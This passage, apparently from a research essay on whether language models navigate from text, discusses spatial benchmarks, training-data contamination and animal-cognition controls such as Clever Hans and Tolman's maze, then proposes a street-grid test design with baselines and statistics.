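Guo and colleagues conclude that training on millions of images builds knowledge of space into the part of the model that processes language. This would explain why the vision models kept an advantage when given no pictures.

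The results for navigation give this conclusion less support. The vision model was ahead by five points in the largest pair and behind by almost five in the smallest. The two eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were almost level on navigation, with or without written reasoning. When they answered without it, more than half of the overall gap between them came from two other types of question. On counting objects across views, the text-only model scored 26.6% and the vision model 43.5%. On spotting objects that could not consistently exist across the views, they scored 26.5% and 45.0%.

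Both models did poorly on the questions most like steering through a city, which ask how a street view changes after a manoeuvre. The text-only model scored 19.3%, the vision model 20.7% and people 64.7%. Guessing would score about 12.5%, judging from the chance score for the whole navigation category.

Written reasoning made more difference than image training. It raised the text-only Qwen3-8B's overall score by 7.1 points, which put that model ahead of its vision counterpart when the vision model answered without reasoning. When both models reasoned, their scores differed by only 0.6 points. One explanation is that image training makes some spatial facts quickly available, and that a text-only model can work out many of them by reasoning in writing.

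The models in these pairs differ in more than their exposure to pictures, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Developers usually build a vision model by training a language model further on images, captions, documents and questions. The additional text could improve the model's answers about described scenes even if the images contributed nothing. Developers may also change how they fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

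The test may favour the vision models. For part of SiT-Bench, Guo and colleagues had models from the Qwen-VL family write the descriptions and questions. The Qwen vision models may interpret text in that style more easily than their text-only counterparts do. Other questions came from published vision tests, which developers of vision models have more reason to include in training. DeepSeek-R1 screened the questions before people reviewed them, partly to remove those that a model could answer by matching keywords. This reduces one kind of shortcut but does not make the models in each pair more alike.

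The results for specialised models also complicate the conclusion about image training. Space-Qwen, a three-billion-parameter model trained specifically for spatial tasks, scored 27.3%, no better than guessing, while the general Qwen vision model of the same size scored 35.5%. Space-Qwen should have done well if practice with spatial images reliably improved a model's grasp of described space. Guo and colleagues suggest that narrow training data may have made such models less flexible or caused them to lose some general knowledge.

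To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same text for the same length of time, then give one copy pictures and the other written descriptions of them. This experiment would also come close to testing Chalmers's prediction that the pictures would give no advantage. The shrinking gap between the Qwen3 models fits this prediction but supports it only weakly, because nobody matched the information in their training.

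### Remembering a city

A model could also navigate by remembering a place from its training data. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces CityNav, a test that encourages multimodal large language models (MLLMs) to do this. The agents receive the name of a destination and photographs of the streets that leave the current intersection, but no map, route instructions, satellite positioning or internet access. The test has 100 pairs of starting points and destinations in each of four cities.

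| City | Average route | Average number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.8 km | 44 |
| São Paulo | 2.0 km | 55 |
| Tokyo | 1.9 km | 80 |
| Vienna | 2.1 km | 60 |

An agent without any knowledge of the city would have little idea which way to turn on these routes. Dalal and colleagues found that current models did poorly with general techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or reflection on their own answers, but substantially better with a method called Verbalization of Path. This method prompts the model at each intersection to write down the exact location of the destination, its own estimated location, and walking directions from one to the other.

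In one run, the destination was One World Trade Center. The model recognised the corner of Broadway and Canal Street, partly from the name of a bank carved on a building. It then planned to go south on Broadway and listed, in the correct order, cross streets it would pass, including Leonard, Worth, Duane, Reade and Chambers, before a right turn at Vesey Street. Most of those streets were still well ahead, and the model had no map, so it must have known them from training.

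The model also wrote that if a street was blocked, it would keep south on Broadway or Church Street and then cut west on Vesey or Barclay. This goes beyond reciting a fixed route and resembles how a person uses a cognitive map, although planning a detour is weaker evidence than completing one. The small Qwen model that Xia and colleagues trained on an invented city could plan routes well but usually failed when the researchers changed a road partway through.

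Remembering a city is a normal part of finding one's way around it, but it is a different ability from working out the layout of an unfamiliar place from descriptions. CityNav tests memory of a city much more than the ability to infer a layout. Its agents also receive images, and the models had trained on both images and text, so their knowledge of Manhattan may come from photographs as well as from guidebooks and addresses.

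GPT-4 could have memorised text about these streets too, since the Touchdown and Map2seq routes are in lower Manhattan. But to use it in VELMA, the model would have had to identify its location. The verbaliser does not include street names, and a blue bench or a gray door could be almost anywhere. Some instructions do name businesses. In one, seeing Dory Oyster Bar means the walker has gone too far, so a model that had memorised the restaurant's address could estimate roughly where the route ends. It would still need the agent's starting point and heading, which the prompt does not give.

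Memory of the street plan therefore probably explains little of GPT-4's success in VELMA. Memorised maps could explain even less of the indoor results, because the buildings in Room-to-Room have no well-known maps. A model could easily have learned from general training, at most, how buildings are usually laid out.

### Routes that may have been in the training data

Contamination, in which a model's training data includes questions or answers from a test later used to evaluate it, is a more direct threat. Room-to-Room, Touchdown and Map2seq were all public before GPT-4's training ended in 2022. Dalal and colleagues think multimodal models have probably seen older street datasets, because researchers have used those datasets so widely. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show how much any model remembers.

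OpenAI did find that portions of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training set, so it left that benchmark out of its results. BIG-bench includes basic navigation tasks, according to Guo and colleagues. If those portions included these tasks, GPT-4 may have been trained on short navigation puzzles in text.

OpenAI also scored GPT-4 on versions of the exams without the questions it had seen in training, and reported the lower of the two scores. Schumann and colleagues have no comparable check for their routes. They kept the final test routes away from the GPT models, which helps keep those routes usable for later tests but doesn't show whether the development routes were already in GPT-4's training data.

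Even if GPT-4 had seen those routes, it would have had trouble using them. The datasets record a route as a path through a graph of panoramas, while VELMA's model has to output words such as "left", so GPT-4 would have had to recall the path for an instruction and convert it into moves. Schumann and colleagues also changed the environment after GPT-4's training had ended, so the exact sequences of moves for their version could not have been in the original training data.

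GPT-4's scores are also evidence against wholesale memorisation, since it failed 90% of the Touchdown routes and 77% of those in Map2seq. It could still have remembered parts of some routes. Because it completed only 23% of the Map2seq routes, a few remembered ones could account for a noticeable share of its successes there.

Contamination could also affect the two text-only models, GPT-3 and Mixtral. Training without images rules out visual experience, but these models may still have read the instructions that researchers use to test them. Touchdown dates from 2018, before GPT-3, and Mixtral came out after all three datasets.

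### What the newest agents receive

Agents built on current models navigate far better than GPT-4 did in 2023. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, which first appeared in July 2026 and now includes newer models, Zhou and colleagues tested 14 multimodal models on 100 routes from the continuous version of Room-to-Room. Success ranged from 38% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 83% for Claude Fable 5.1. One person using the same interface succeeded on 94%. On RxR, another set of indoor routes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 89% and the person on 83%.

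These models had no verbaliser to find landmarks for them. Each time a model requested a view, it received one 512×512-pixel colour image from a forward-facing camera. It could move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The interface provided no position, depth measurements, map, suggested waypoints or collision reports. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that software around the model must do most of the navigating.

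The models had trained on images and also navigated from images, so these results are not evidence about learning from text. Contamination is also a concern, because Zhou and colleagues could not verify whether developers had trained the models on these benchmarks, and Room-to-Room had been public for about nine years.

The models have also begun to control simulated bodies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November 2026 with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts.

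That figure understates how well the models could navigate, because most of the tasks required the robot to use its hands. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every scene. By contrast, no model finished with even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

The phrase "language models" in that test's title could mislead a reader who remembers the argument over text-only training. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, uses "LLM" for agents such as Claude but notes that they now work with more than language. A "language model" that succeeded at a task in 2020 would usually have been trained only on text, which is no longer usual in 2026.

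The table separates what a model trained on from what it received during a test.

| | Received text descriptions | Received camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text only | GPT-3, Mixtral and Llama in Street View; the text-only Qwen models on SiT-Bench | not possible without further training |
| Trained on images as well | GPT-4 in Street View and indoors; GPT-5.2 in *Theory of Space* | Claude Fable 5.1 on indoor routes; GPT-6.2 Astra in the humanoid robot |

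Only the results in the top-left cell are direct evidence on whether language training is enough. The most impressive scores are in the bottom-right cell, so the rise from GPT-3's 9% on Map2seq to Claude Fable 5.1's 83% indoors does not measure progress in text-only navigation. The two scores also come from different routes.

A model that navigates well from images may not do equally well from text. In *Theory of Space*, GPT-5.2 did much better with text than with images, but GPT-6 Astra did worse with text in a small robot test. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had the model pick up objects with a real two-armed robot and put them in containers. When it steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes with several objects and containers. When it chose preset motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of 20 simpler scenes.

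The text descriptions may not have caused that difference, because preset motions also leave a model less room to adjust its grip. Anthropic likewise found that a model's success with a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Its models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

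## Controls that separate situated competence from shortcuts

If the link between a model and a robot can determine whether the robot succeeds, the text that describes a street to a model can also determine whether the model succeeds. A test of situated competence therefore has to vary the description as well as the place and the task, and researchers have to work out in advance what each rival explanation predicts. Psychologists have long had to make such predictions when testing animals, which cannot explain how they reached an answer, and several of the most useful controls come from those experiments.

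### Clever Hans and hidden cues

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission whose members included a circus manager and a zoo director found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance.

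In one test of the horse Clever Hans, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered him a number that the other man did not know, then asked him for the sum. Hans got three of 31 sums right, according to a book passage quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). In other trials, he answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. People who knew the answer tensed slightly as the taps approached it and relaxed at the right one, without realising it, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

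The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but his real skill was reading the people who questioned him. The landmark sentences in VELMA may give the model a comparable hint, because they appear only where landmarks named in the instruction are in view. Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer. A similar control for VELMA would use a verbaliser that describes whatever is in view and never receives the instruction or the goal.

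Pfungst argued that the horse Clever Hans got his answers by watching his questioners' movements. Some critics consider this case incomplete because Pfungst never got Hans to give wrong answers by making those movements on purpose. Researchers can easily run the equivalent test on a text-driven agent by changing one sentence in its observations and checking whether its route changes as that sentence implies.

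*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar surprise with rats, which see colour poorly but seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, when they were in fact smelling the paint. The paper defines shortcuts as rules that work on test items like those in training but fail on items that differ systematically. In its toy example, a neural network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which every star is at the top right or bottom left and every moon is in one of the other two corners. The network could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, and more images of the same kind cannot show which rule it learned. Images with the stars in the moons' corners show that it used position.

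Street routes have the same weakness if the landmarks always appear in the order the instruction mentions them. A test needs some routes on which an agent that tracks its position would move differently from one that only keeps its place in the instruction.

Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its results. A script that completes the same routes as an agent is not an adequate explanation of the agent's behaviour if the two would behave differently on other routes.

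Tests can also underestimate an agent. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance). Babies look longer at puppet-show objects that float without support, which suggests they know that things fall. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle does not always uncover an ability, though. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to test whether chimpanzees fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts, but he did not learn its grammar.

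A navigation test therefore needs controls that remove help, as Pfungst's did, and controls that remove obstacles, as the puppet shows did.

### Tolman's maze and Bennett's objection

In 1946, Edward Tolman, the psychologist who coined the term "cognitive map", and two colleagues blocked the path by which rats had learned to reach food and opened several new ones (Kim, 2022, *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*). According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had only learned which movements led to food should have chosen a path close to the old one, such as path 9 or 10. Rats with a map should have chosen a path that pointed towards the food, such as path 6. Public Radio East reports that the rats chose a path that pointed towards the food.

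Bennett (1996) writes more cautiously in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* that the maze "occasionally resulted in novel short-cutting". Bennett also argues that even a reliable new shortcut need not show a cognitive map, because it has three simpler explanations. Each explanation has an equivalent in a text-driven test.

| Simpler explanation | Equivalent with text | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The animal had taken the route before | The route is in the prompt or the training data | Generate a new layout for every run |
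| The animal used path integration | The model adds up the moves in its record | Ask for a route between places on separate walks, or move the agent without describing the movement |
| The animal saw a familiar landmark from a new angle and headed for it | The verbaliser mentions the goal while the agent is still some way off | Name a place only when the agent reaches it |

Experiments on honeybees illustrate the problem with landmarks. In 1986, a researcher reported that bees took new shortcuts between two feeding sites. Other groups either could not reproduce the result or reproduced it only when the bees could see prominent landmarks on the far side.

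Bennett found no study of any species, including humans, that had ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks as explanations, and proposed dropping the term "cognitive map". But few people would conclude that humans lack such maps. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Researchers would show this bias if they denied that a language model has a map because they couldn't rule out explanations that nobody has ruled out for humans either.

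The evidence on animals has improved somewhat since then. Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, knew of three studies that had neutralised path integration, and in all three, animals took new routes. They still proposed that animals do this without a cognitive map, by combining path integration with learned associations.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Bennett quotes the psychologist Gallistel, who counts any representation of space in an animal's nervous system as a cognitive map if the animal uses it to plan movements. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* suggests that animals build maps through path integration, recording the positions of things in the same coordinates they use to track their own movements. If so, path integration is a component of the map rather than an alternative to it. A test can avoid much of this argument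 by measuring three abilities separately: returning to the start, joining two walks, and finding a way around a closed street.

### Two walks in one town

Suppose a town's streets form a square grid, with a street along every side of every block, and the prompt says so. An agent starts at a fountain, facing north. It walks 2 blocks to a bakery, turns right and walks 3 blocks to a library. On a separate walk, it goes 4 blocks east from the fountain to a school. The verbaliser names each place only when the agent is there.

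Writing positions as (blocks east, blocks north), with the fountain at (0, 0), the places are:

bakery = (0, 2)

library = (0, 2) + (3, 0) = (3, 2)

school = (4, 0)

The agent is now at the library, facing east, and receives one of four tasks.

| Task | One shortest route | Blocks | What is enough to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the fountain, all streets open | turn around, 3 blocks, left, 2 blocks | 5 | reversing the first walk |
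| Return to the fountain, library–bakery street closed | right, 2 blocks, right, 3 blocks | 5 | path integration |
| Go to the school, library–bakery street closed | right, 2 blocks, left, 1 block | 3 | joining the two walks |
| Return to the fountain, street south of the library also closed | forward 1 block, right, 2 blocks, right, 4 blocks | 7 | adding up the walk and searching for an open way round |

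An agent can't retrace its route to the fountain once the street to the bakery closes. If it has added up its movements, it can still work out that the fountain is 3 blocks west and 2 blocks south. Because it is facing east, it turns right to go south and right again to go west.

Going to the school requires information from both walks:

(4, 0) − (3, 2) = (1, −2)

The school is 1 block east and 2 blocks south of the library, so the shortest route is 3 blocks long. An agent that can only return to the fountain and repeat the second walk travels 5 + 4 = 9 blocks. This agent and one that takes the shortest route both reach the school, so researchers have to record route length as well as success rate to tell them apart.

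Most of these tasks have several shortest routes. For example, the agent could also reach the school by going forward 1 block, turning right and walking 2 blocks. A fair scoring program therefore replays the moves on the grid instead of comparing the agent's words with a reference answer. An agent that chose randomly among the open streets at each crossroads would take one of the three shortest routes to the school about 6% of the time (3 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4), even if it always stopped at the right moment.

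A shortcut can solve the second task in the example. The walk out was "2 blocks, right, 3 blocks", and the answer is "right, 2 blocks, right, 3 blocks". Because the two routes form a rectangle, an agent could repeat the turn and the distances in their original order without tracking anything. A longer walk removes this pattern. If the agent turns left at the library and walks 1 more block, it is at (3, 3), facing north, and one shortest way back is "left, 3 blocks, left, 3 blocks". The second 3 is the sum of the 2 blocks and the 1 block that the agent walked north on separate legs.

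Exchanging left and right exposes a habit of favoring one direction. In the mirrored town, the agent turns left at the bakery and the school is 4 blocks west of the fountain. The way back is "left, 2 blocks, left, 3 blocks", and the way to the school is "left, 2 blocks, right, 1 block". An agent that habitually answers "right" would make the correct first turn in two of the original tasks but not in their mirror images. Counting a layout as solved only if the agent succeeds in both versions removes much of the benefit of this habit.

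Invented names, such as "dovrel" for the fountain and "zeffin" for the school, stop the agent from using general knowledge, for example that schools and libraries are often close together. But unfamiliar words may be harder for a model to tell apart. Researchers can check this by swapping familiar names, calling the library "the bakery" and vice versa. If performance falls with invented names but not with swapped ones, the unfamiliar words are a more likely cause than the loss of general knowledge.

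Researchers can reduce the agent's reliance on its record of turns by moving it to the library without telling it which way it now faces. They tell it only that the closed street to the bakery is on its left. The bakery lies to the west, so the agent must be facing north. It can reach the school by turning right, walking 1 block, turning right again and walking 2 blocks. It could not work this out from its last recorded heading, which was east.

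### The controls and what each would exclude

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites recent guidelines that stress construct validity in testing language models, meaning how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. No single control can establish construct validity for a navigation test, because each rules out only some of the other explanations for a model's success.

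| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Result expected if the agent is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that moves at random | luck | the model does far better |
| Agent that only goes forward | a habit of going straight | the model does far better, especially on routes with turns |
| String-matching script | matching words in the instruction and the observation | the model does better, most clearly where the matching words appear in the wrong place |
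| Missing observations | following the instruction or typical routes without using the surroundings | performance falls towards that of the simple agents |
| Observations shuffled between places | reacting to familiar words wherever they occur | performance falls |
| One false observation | ignoring the detail in question | the route changes as the false sentence implies |
| New, mirrored and renamed layouts | memory, a bias towards one side, or general knowledge of towns | performance stays about the same |
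| Changed wording | dependence on set phrases | performance stays about the same |
| Simpler verbaliser | tracking by the software | performance may fall but stays well above that of the simple agents |
| Matched models with and without image training | a need for visual training | the text-only model also succeeds |
| People who receive the same text | descriptions that leave out necessary information | at least some people succeed |
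| Changes to the model's activations | position information that is present but unused | moves change to suit the altered position |

The string-matching script should be as good as a programmer can reasonably make it, because a weak script makes any model look competent. The script should also receive exactly the same sentences as the model, including announcements of intersections.

Shuffling a description is a useful control only if it destroys information. Reordering sentences may not do that. "From the bakery, turn right and walk 3 blocks to the library" still makes sense before the sentence about reaching the bakery, because a careful reader can work out the order, and a competent agent should too. If researchers instead attach the library's description to the bakery's corner, the agent should go wrong.

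False observations work best when they are consistent with the rest of the prompt. Suppose the text places the bakery 3 blocks from the fountain instead of 2. The library is then at (3, 3), and the route to the school becomes "right, 3 blocks, left, 1 block". An agent that still walks 2 blocks is not using the distance it read. If the false sentence contradicts another one, there may be no right answer, and looking around again would be more sensible than following either sentence.

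A simpler verbaliser requires the model to infer more. One version could state the agent's coordinates and heading at every step, another only which landmarks are on its left and right, and a third only what lies directly ahead, so that the agent has to turn to find out more. An agent that does well with all three can't be relying on the verbaliser to calculate its position. VELMA's ablation removed landmarks but kept the intersection announcements, so it tested only part of the verbaliser's contribution.

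The last control requires access to the model's activations, and a successful probe would not replace it. In the example, researchers might change the model's internal record of the library's position from (3, 2) to (3, 3) while leaving the text the same. If the model then walks 3 blocks south instead of 2, it is using that record. To check that the route didn't change just because the activations were disturbed, they would also make changes of the same size in unrelated directions in activation space, which should not produce the same new route.

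### Baselines in *Lost on Campus*

*Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these controls in a test set in 15 outdoor scenes on a university campus, reconstructed from video. A model receives a picture of its goal and camera views to the front, left and right, and must move through the scene and stop at the goal. Because the model navigates from images, the results are not evidence about text-only navigation, but the design of the baselines also applies to text-only tests.

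The table gives success rates on the same 150 runs, where stopping within 5 metres of the goal counts as success.

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.7% |
| Random actions, with forward chosen at least half the time | 2.7% |
| Program that picks the action whose view best matches the goal picture | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.7% |
| Program that knows the goal's position and the shortest path | 100% |

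The image-matching program is the nearest equivalent of a string-matching script. Qwen succeeded more than five times as often, so simple matching does not explain its result. A more elaborate script, with rules for exploring and backing out of dead ends, might have come closer.

The program in the last row scored 100%, which shows that every goal was reachable with the available actions. But that program knew the goal's position, so its score doesn't show that the camera views contained enough information to find the goal. A text-based test needs a stronger check, namely a program that can work out a route from the verbaliser's sentences alone.

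Zheng and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about the campus and tested Qwen on them with and without the images. On questions about which actions the agent had just taken, Qwen scored 82.5% with images and 44.2% without. The score without images is well above the 16.7% expected from random guessing, but it is below the 46.6% from always choosing the most common answer, so it doesn't show that Qwen could infer the actions without the images. In a street test where most moves are "forward", a model could likewise beat random guessing by always choosing "forward".

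In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a top-down map showing its position, its heading and the goal. Success rose by only 10 points. Not knowing where it was therefore explained some of the failures, but many remained even with the map.

When Zheng and colleagues tested the same models indoors, with distances and step sizes scaled down to match, the models scored 21 to 42 points higher. The researchers suspect that indoor scenes offer easier cues, such as a refrigerator probably being near a kitchen. They acknowledge that the two settings also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate that cause. An experiment with described rooms could isolate it by keeping the layout the same and moving the refrigerator into the bathroom.

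### Whether written coordinates count

A model that can reason in writing might solve the library problem by noting "library (3, 2), school (4, 0)" and subtracting. The definition of situated competence allows such notes, although some readers will feel that this is geometry rather than navigation. A ship's navigator also works on paper when plotting a course, and still knows where the ship is.

It matters more whether the software or the model produced the coordinates. If the verbaliser states "You are at (3, 2)", the software has tracked the agent's position, and the model only has to subtract. The model does the tracking itself when it works out (3, 2) from "2 blocks", "right" and "3 blocks". In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues report that models rarely asked for exact coordinates, although they could request them for any object in view at a small penalty.

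Coordinates alone are also not enough when streets close, because they place the fountain 3 blocks west and 2 blocks south of the library but don't show which streets the agent can use. In the last of the four tasks, the agent has to combine the coordinates with a record of closures and walk away from the fountain at first. Rivers with a single bridge, one-way streets and dead ends would have the same effect, and simply adding up blocks would not work where streets meet at odd angles.

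To test whether a model has a cognitive map before it starts to write, researchers could ask for the next move in one word, without notes, and compare the result with the same model's performance when it can write notes. If the model succeeds only with notes, the competence belongs to the model and notes together. That is enough for many practical purposes, but it does not show that the model has an internal map. Editing the notes would show whether the model relies on them.

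### Failures that the interface causes

An agent may work out the correct route and still fail because it writes "head south" where the program accepts only "left", "right" or "forward". The simplest precaution is to record every answer that the program cannot interpret. Jiang and colleagues asked 49,372 separate questions in their maze experiments, and their program could interpret every answer, so formatting errors did not affect those scores.

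Models may also fail at navigation because they have trouble reading a long description. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues asked questions about the text of the maze that required no navigation. The models could read single rows, but their accuracy at counting all the open squares fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 20% in the largest. Models may therefore struggle with large mazes partly because they have trouble combining many items from a long text, whether or not those items concern space. For the street grid, researchers could ask how many places the agent visited or which one it visited last.

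A model's score also depends on its prompt. When Zheng and colleagues removed general advice about navigation from Qwen's prompt, its success fell from 34.1% to 27.3%. When they removed the field for written reasoning, success fell only to 31.2%, but the average path grew from 14 to 49 metres. A low score with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Researchers should compare several prompts on practice layouts, then test the best one on new layouts so that they don't tune the prompt to the test.

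Evaluators also have to decide which difficulties are part of the skill and which are only obstacles to showing it. In *Lost on Campus*, InternVL3.5-8B came within 5 metres of the goal in 48.6% of runs but stopped there in only 13.7%. Its path may often have crossed the right spot by chance, and recognising the goal is part of the task. By contrast, if a verbaliser failed to mention the goal when the agent reached it, even a perfect navigator might not stop.

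Tests with people can reveal such omissions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on abstract puzzles, notes that average scores could change with pay, time pressure and the choice of participants. Whether anyone can solve a puzzle is a more stable measure of human competence. In a text-driven test, a description contains enough information if even a few readers can find the way from it. If nobody can, a model's failure is little evidence of how well it navigates.

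Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons of humans and machines on the same task help support accurate claims about machines. In a text navigation test, this would mean giving people the same sentences as the model, one step at a time, with the same action words and no picture of the town. If the model may write notes, people should have pencil and paper.

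### How many layouts are enough

If an agent completes 16 of 20 layouts, its success rate is 80%, but its true rate could be quite different. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. For a success rate p in n independent runs, the Wilson interval runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repetitions of an experiment, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

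| Layouts | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Twenty layouts could be enough to show that an agent performs better than chance, but not that rewording did not reduce its performance. Using several hundred would be practical, since a program can generate the towns and the descriptions.

Some published differences between conditions are small enough to be chance. On small mazes, GPT-4o solved 15% from lists of coordinates and 14% from maps drawn in characters, with 150 mazes for each format. The intervals, 10% to 21% and 9% to 21%, overlap almost completely, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that either format is better for that model. DeepSeek-V3's intervals are far apart, at 62% to 77% for coordinates and 3% to 10% for character maps. In *Lost on Campus*, the map without any marked positions raised Qwen's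 success by 4 points, but that is only six of 150 runs and could easily be luck.

Testing the agent on the same layouts in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 original towns and 70 of their mirror images. If it solves 12 towns only in the original version and 2 only in the mirrored one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact test gives about a 1% probability of a split at least this uneven if mirroring makes no difference. With 25 and 15 instead, the gap is still 10 points, but the probability is about 15%. The totals alone don't distinguish the two cases, so researchers should publish the result for each layout in both conditions.

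Results should also be counted by layout rather than by question. Four questions about one town are not four independent tests, because a single misreading of "right" could make all four answers wrong. With a dozen controls and several models, a few differences will look significant by chance, so an isolated unexpected result needs to be retested on new layouts.

### Grading the results

The table grades the conclusions that different patterns of results would justify, assuming enough layouts and no fault in the interface.

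| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats random and forward-only agents but not the string-matching script | It responds to useful cues | whether it tracks anything |
| It beats the script but fails on new or mirrored layouts | It has a skill limited to familiar routes or phrases | whether it could learn a more general one |
| It copes with new layouts and wording but fails with the simpler verbaliser | The model and its software navigate competently together | how much the model could do with less help |
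| It returns to the fountain by a new route but goes to the school by way of the fountain | It has situated competence based on path integration | whether it can relate places from separate walks |
| It joins the walks, gets around closures and recovers after someone moves it | It has broad situated competence and behaves as if it had a cognitive map | the form of the map, and whether it is internal or in written notes |
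| In addition, altering an internal position changes its moves to match | It uses an internal representation of position | whether that representation covers the whole layout |

A model's training should be considered separately from its test results. Even the best pattern in the table would show that the skill emerges from language training only if the model was trained on text alone and had no practice in navigation. If a model also trained on images succeeded where an otherwise well-matched text-only model failed, that would be good evidence that images help, but only for models of that size and kind.

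Failures justify weaker conclusions than successes. A model that fails where people succeed with the same text probably lacks the ability under that prompt and verbaliser. Researchers would have to try other prompts, allow written reasoning and check that the model can read the description before concluding that it lacks the ability altogether. The researchers who worked with Nim Chimpsky made a similar change when they used signs instead of speech.

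Researchers should set the pass marks before they run the test. Otherwise, either side can explain away almost any result it dislikes, by blaming a failure on the interface or attributing a success to another cue. For the street grid, they could decide in advance that an agent passes if it takes a shortest route to the school in at least 80% of 400 new towns, succeeds in the mirrored versions of at least 90% of the towns it solved, and beats the best script by at least 20 points. These numbers are arbitrary, but both sides could agree to them before knowing who would benefit.
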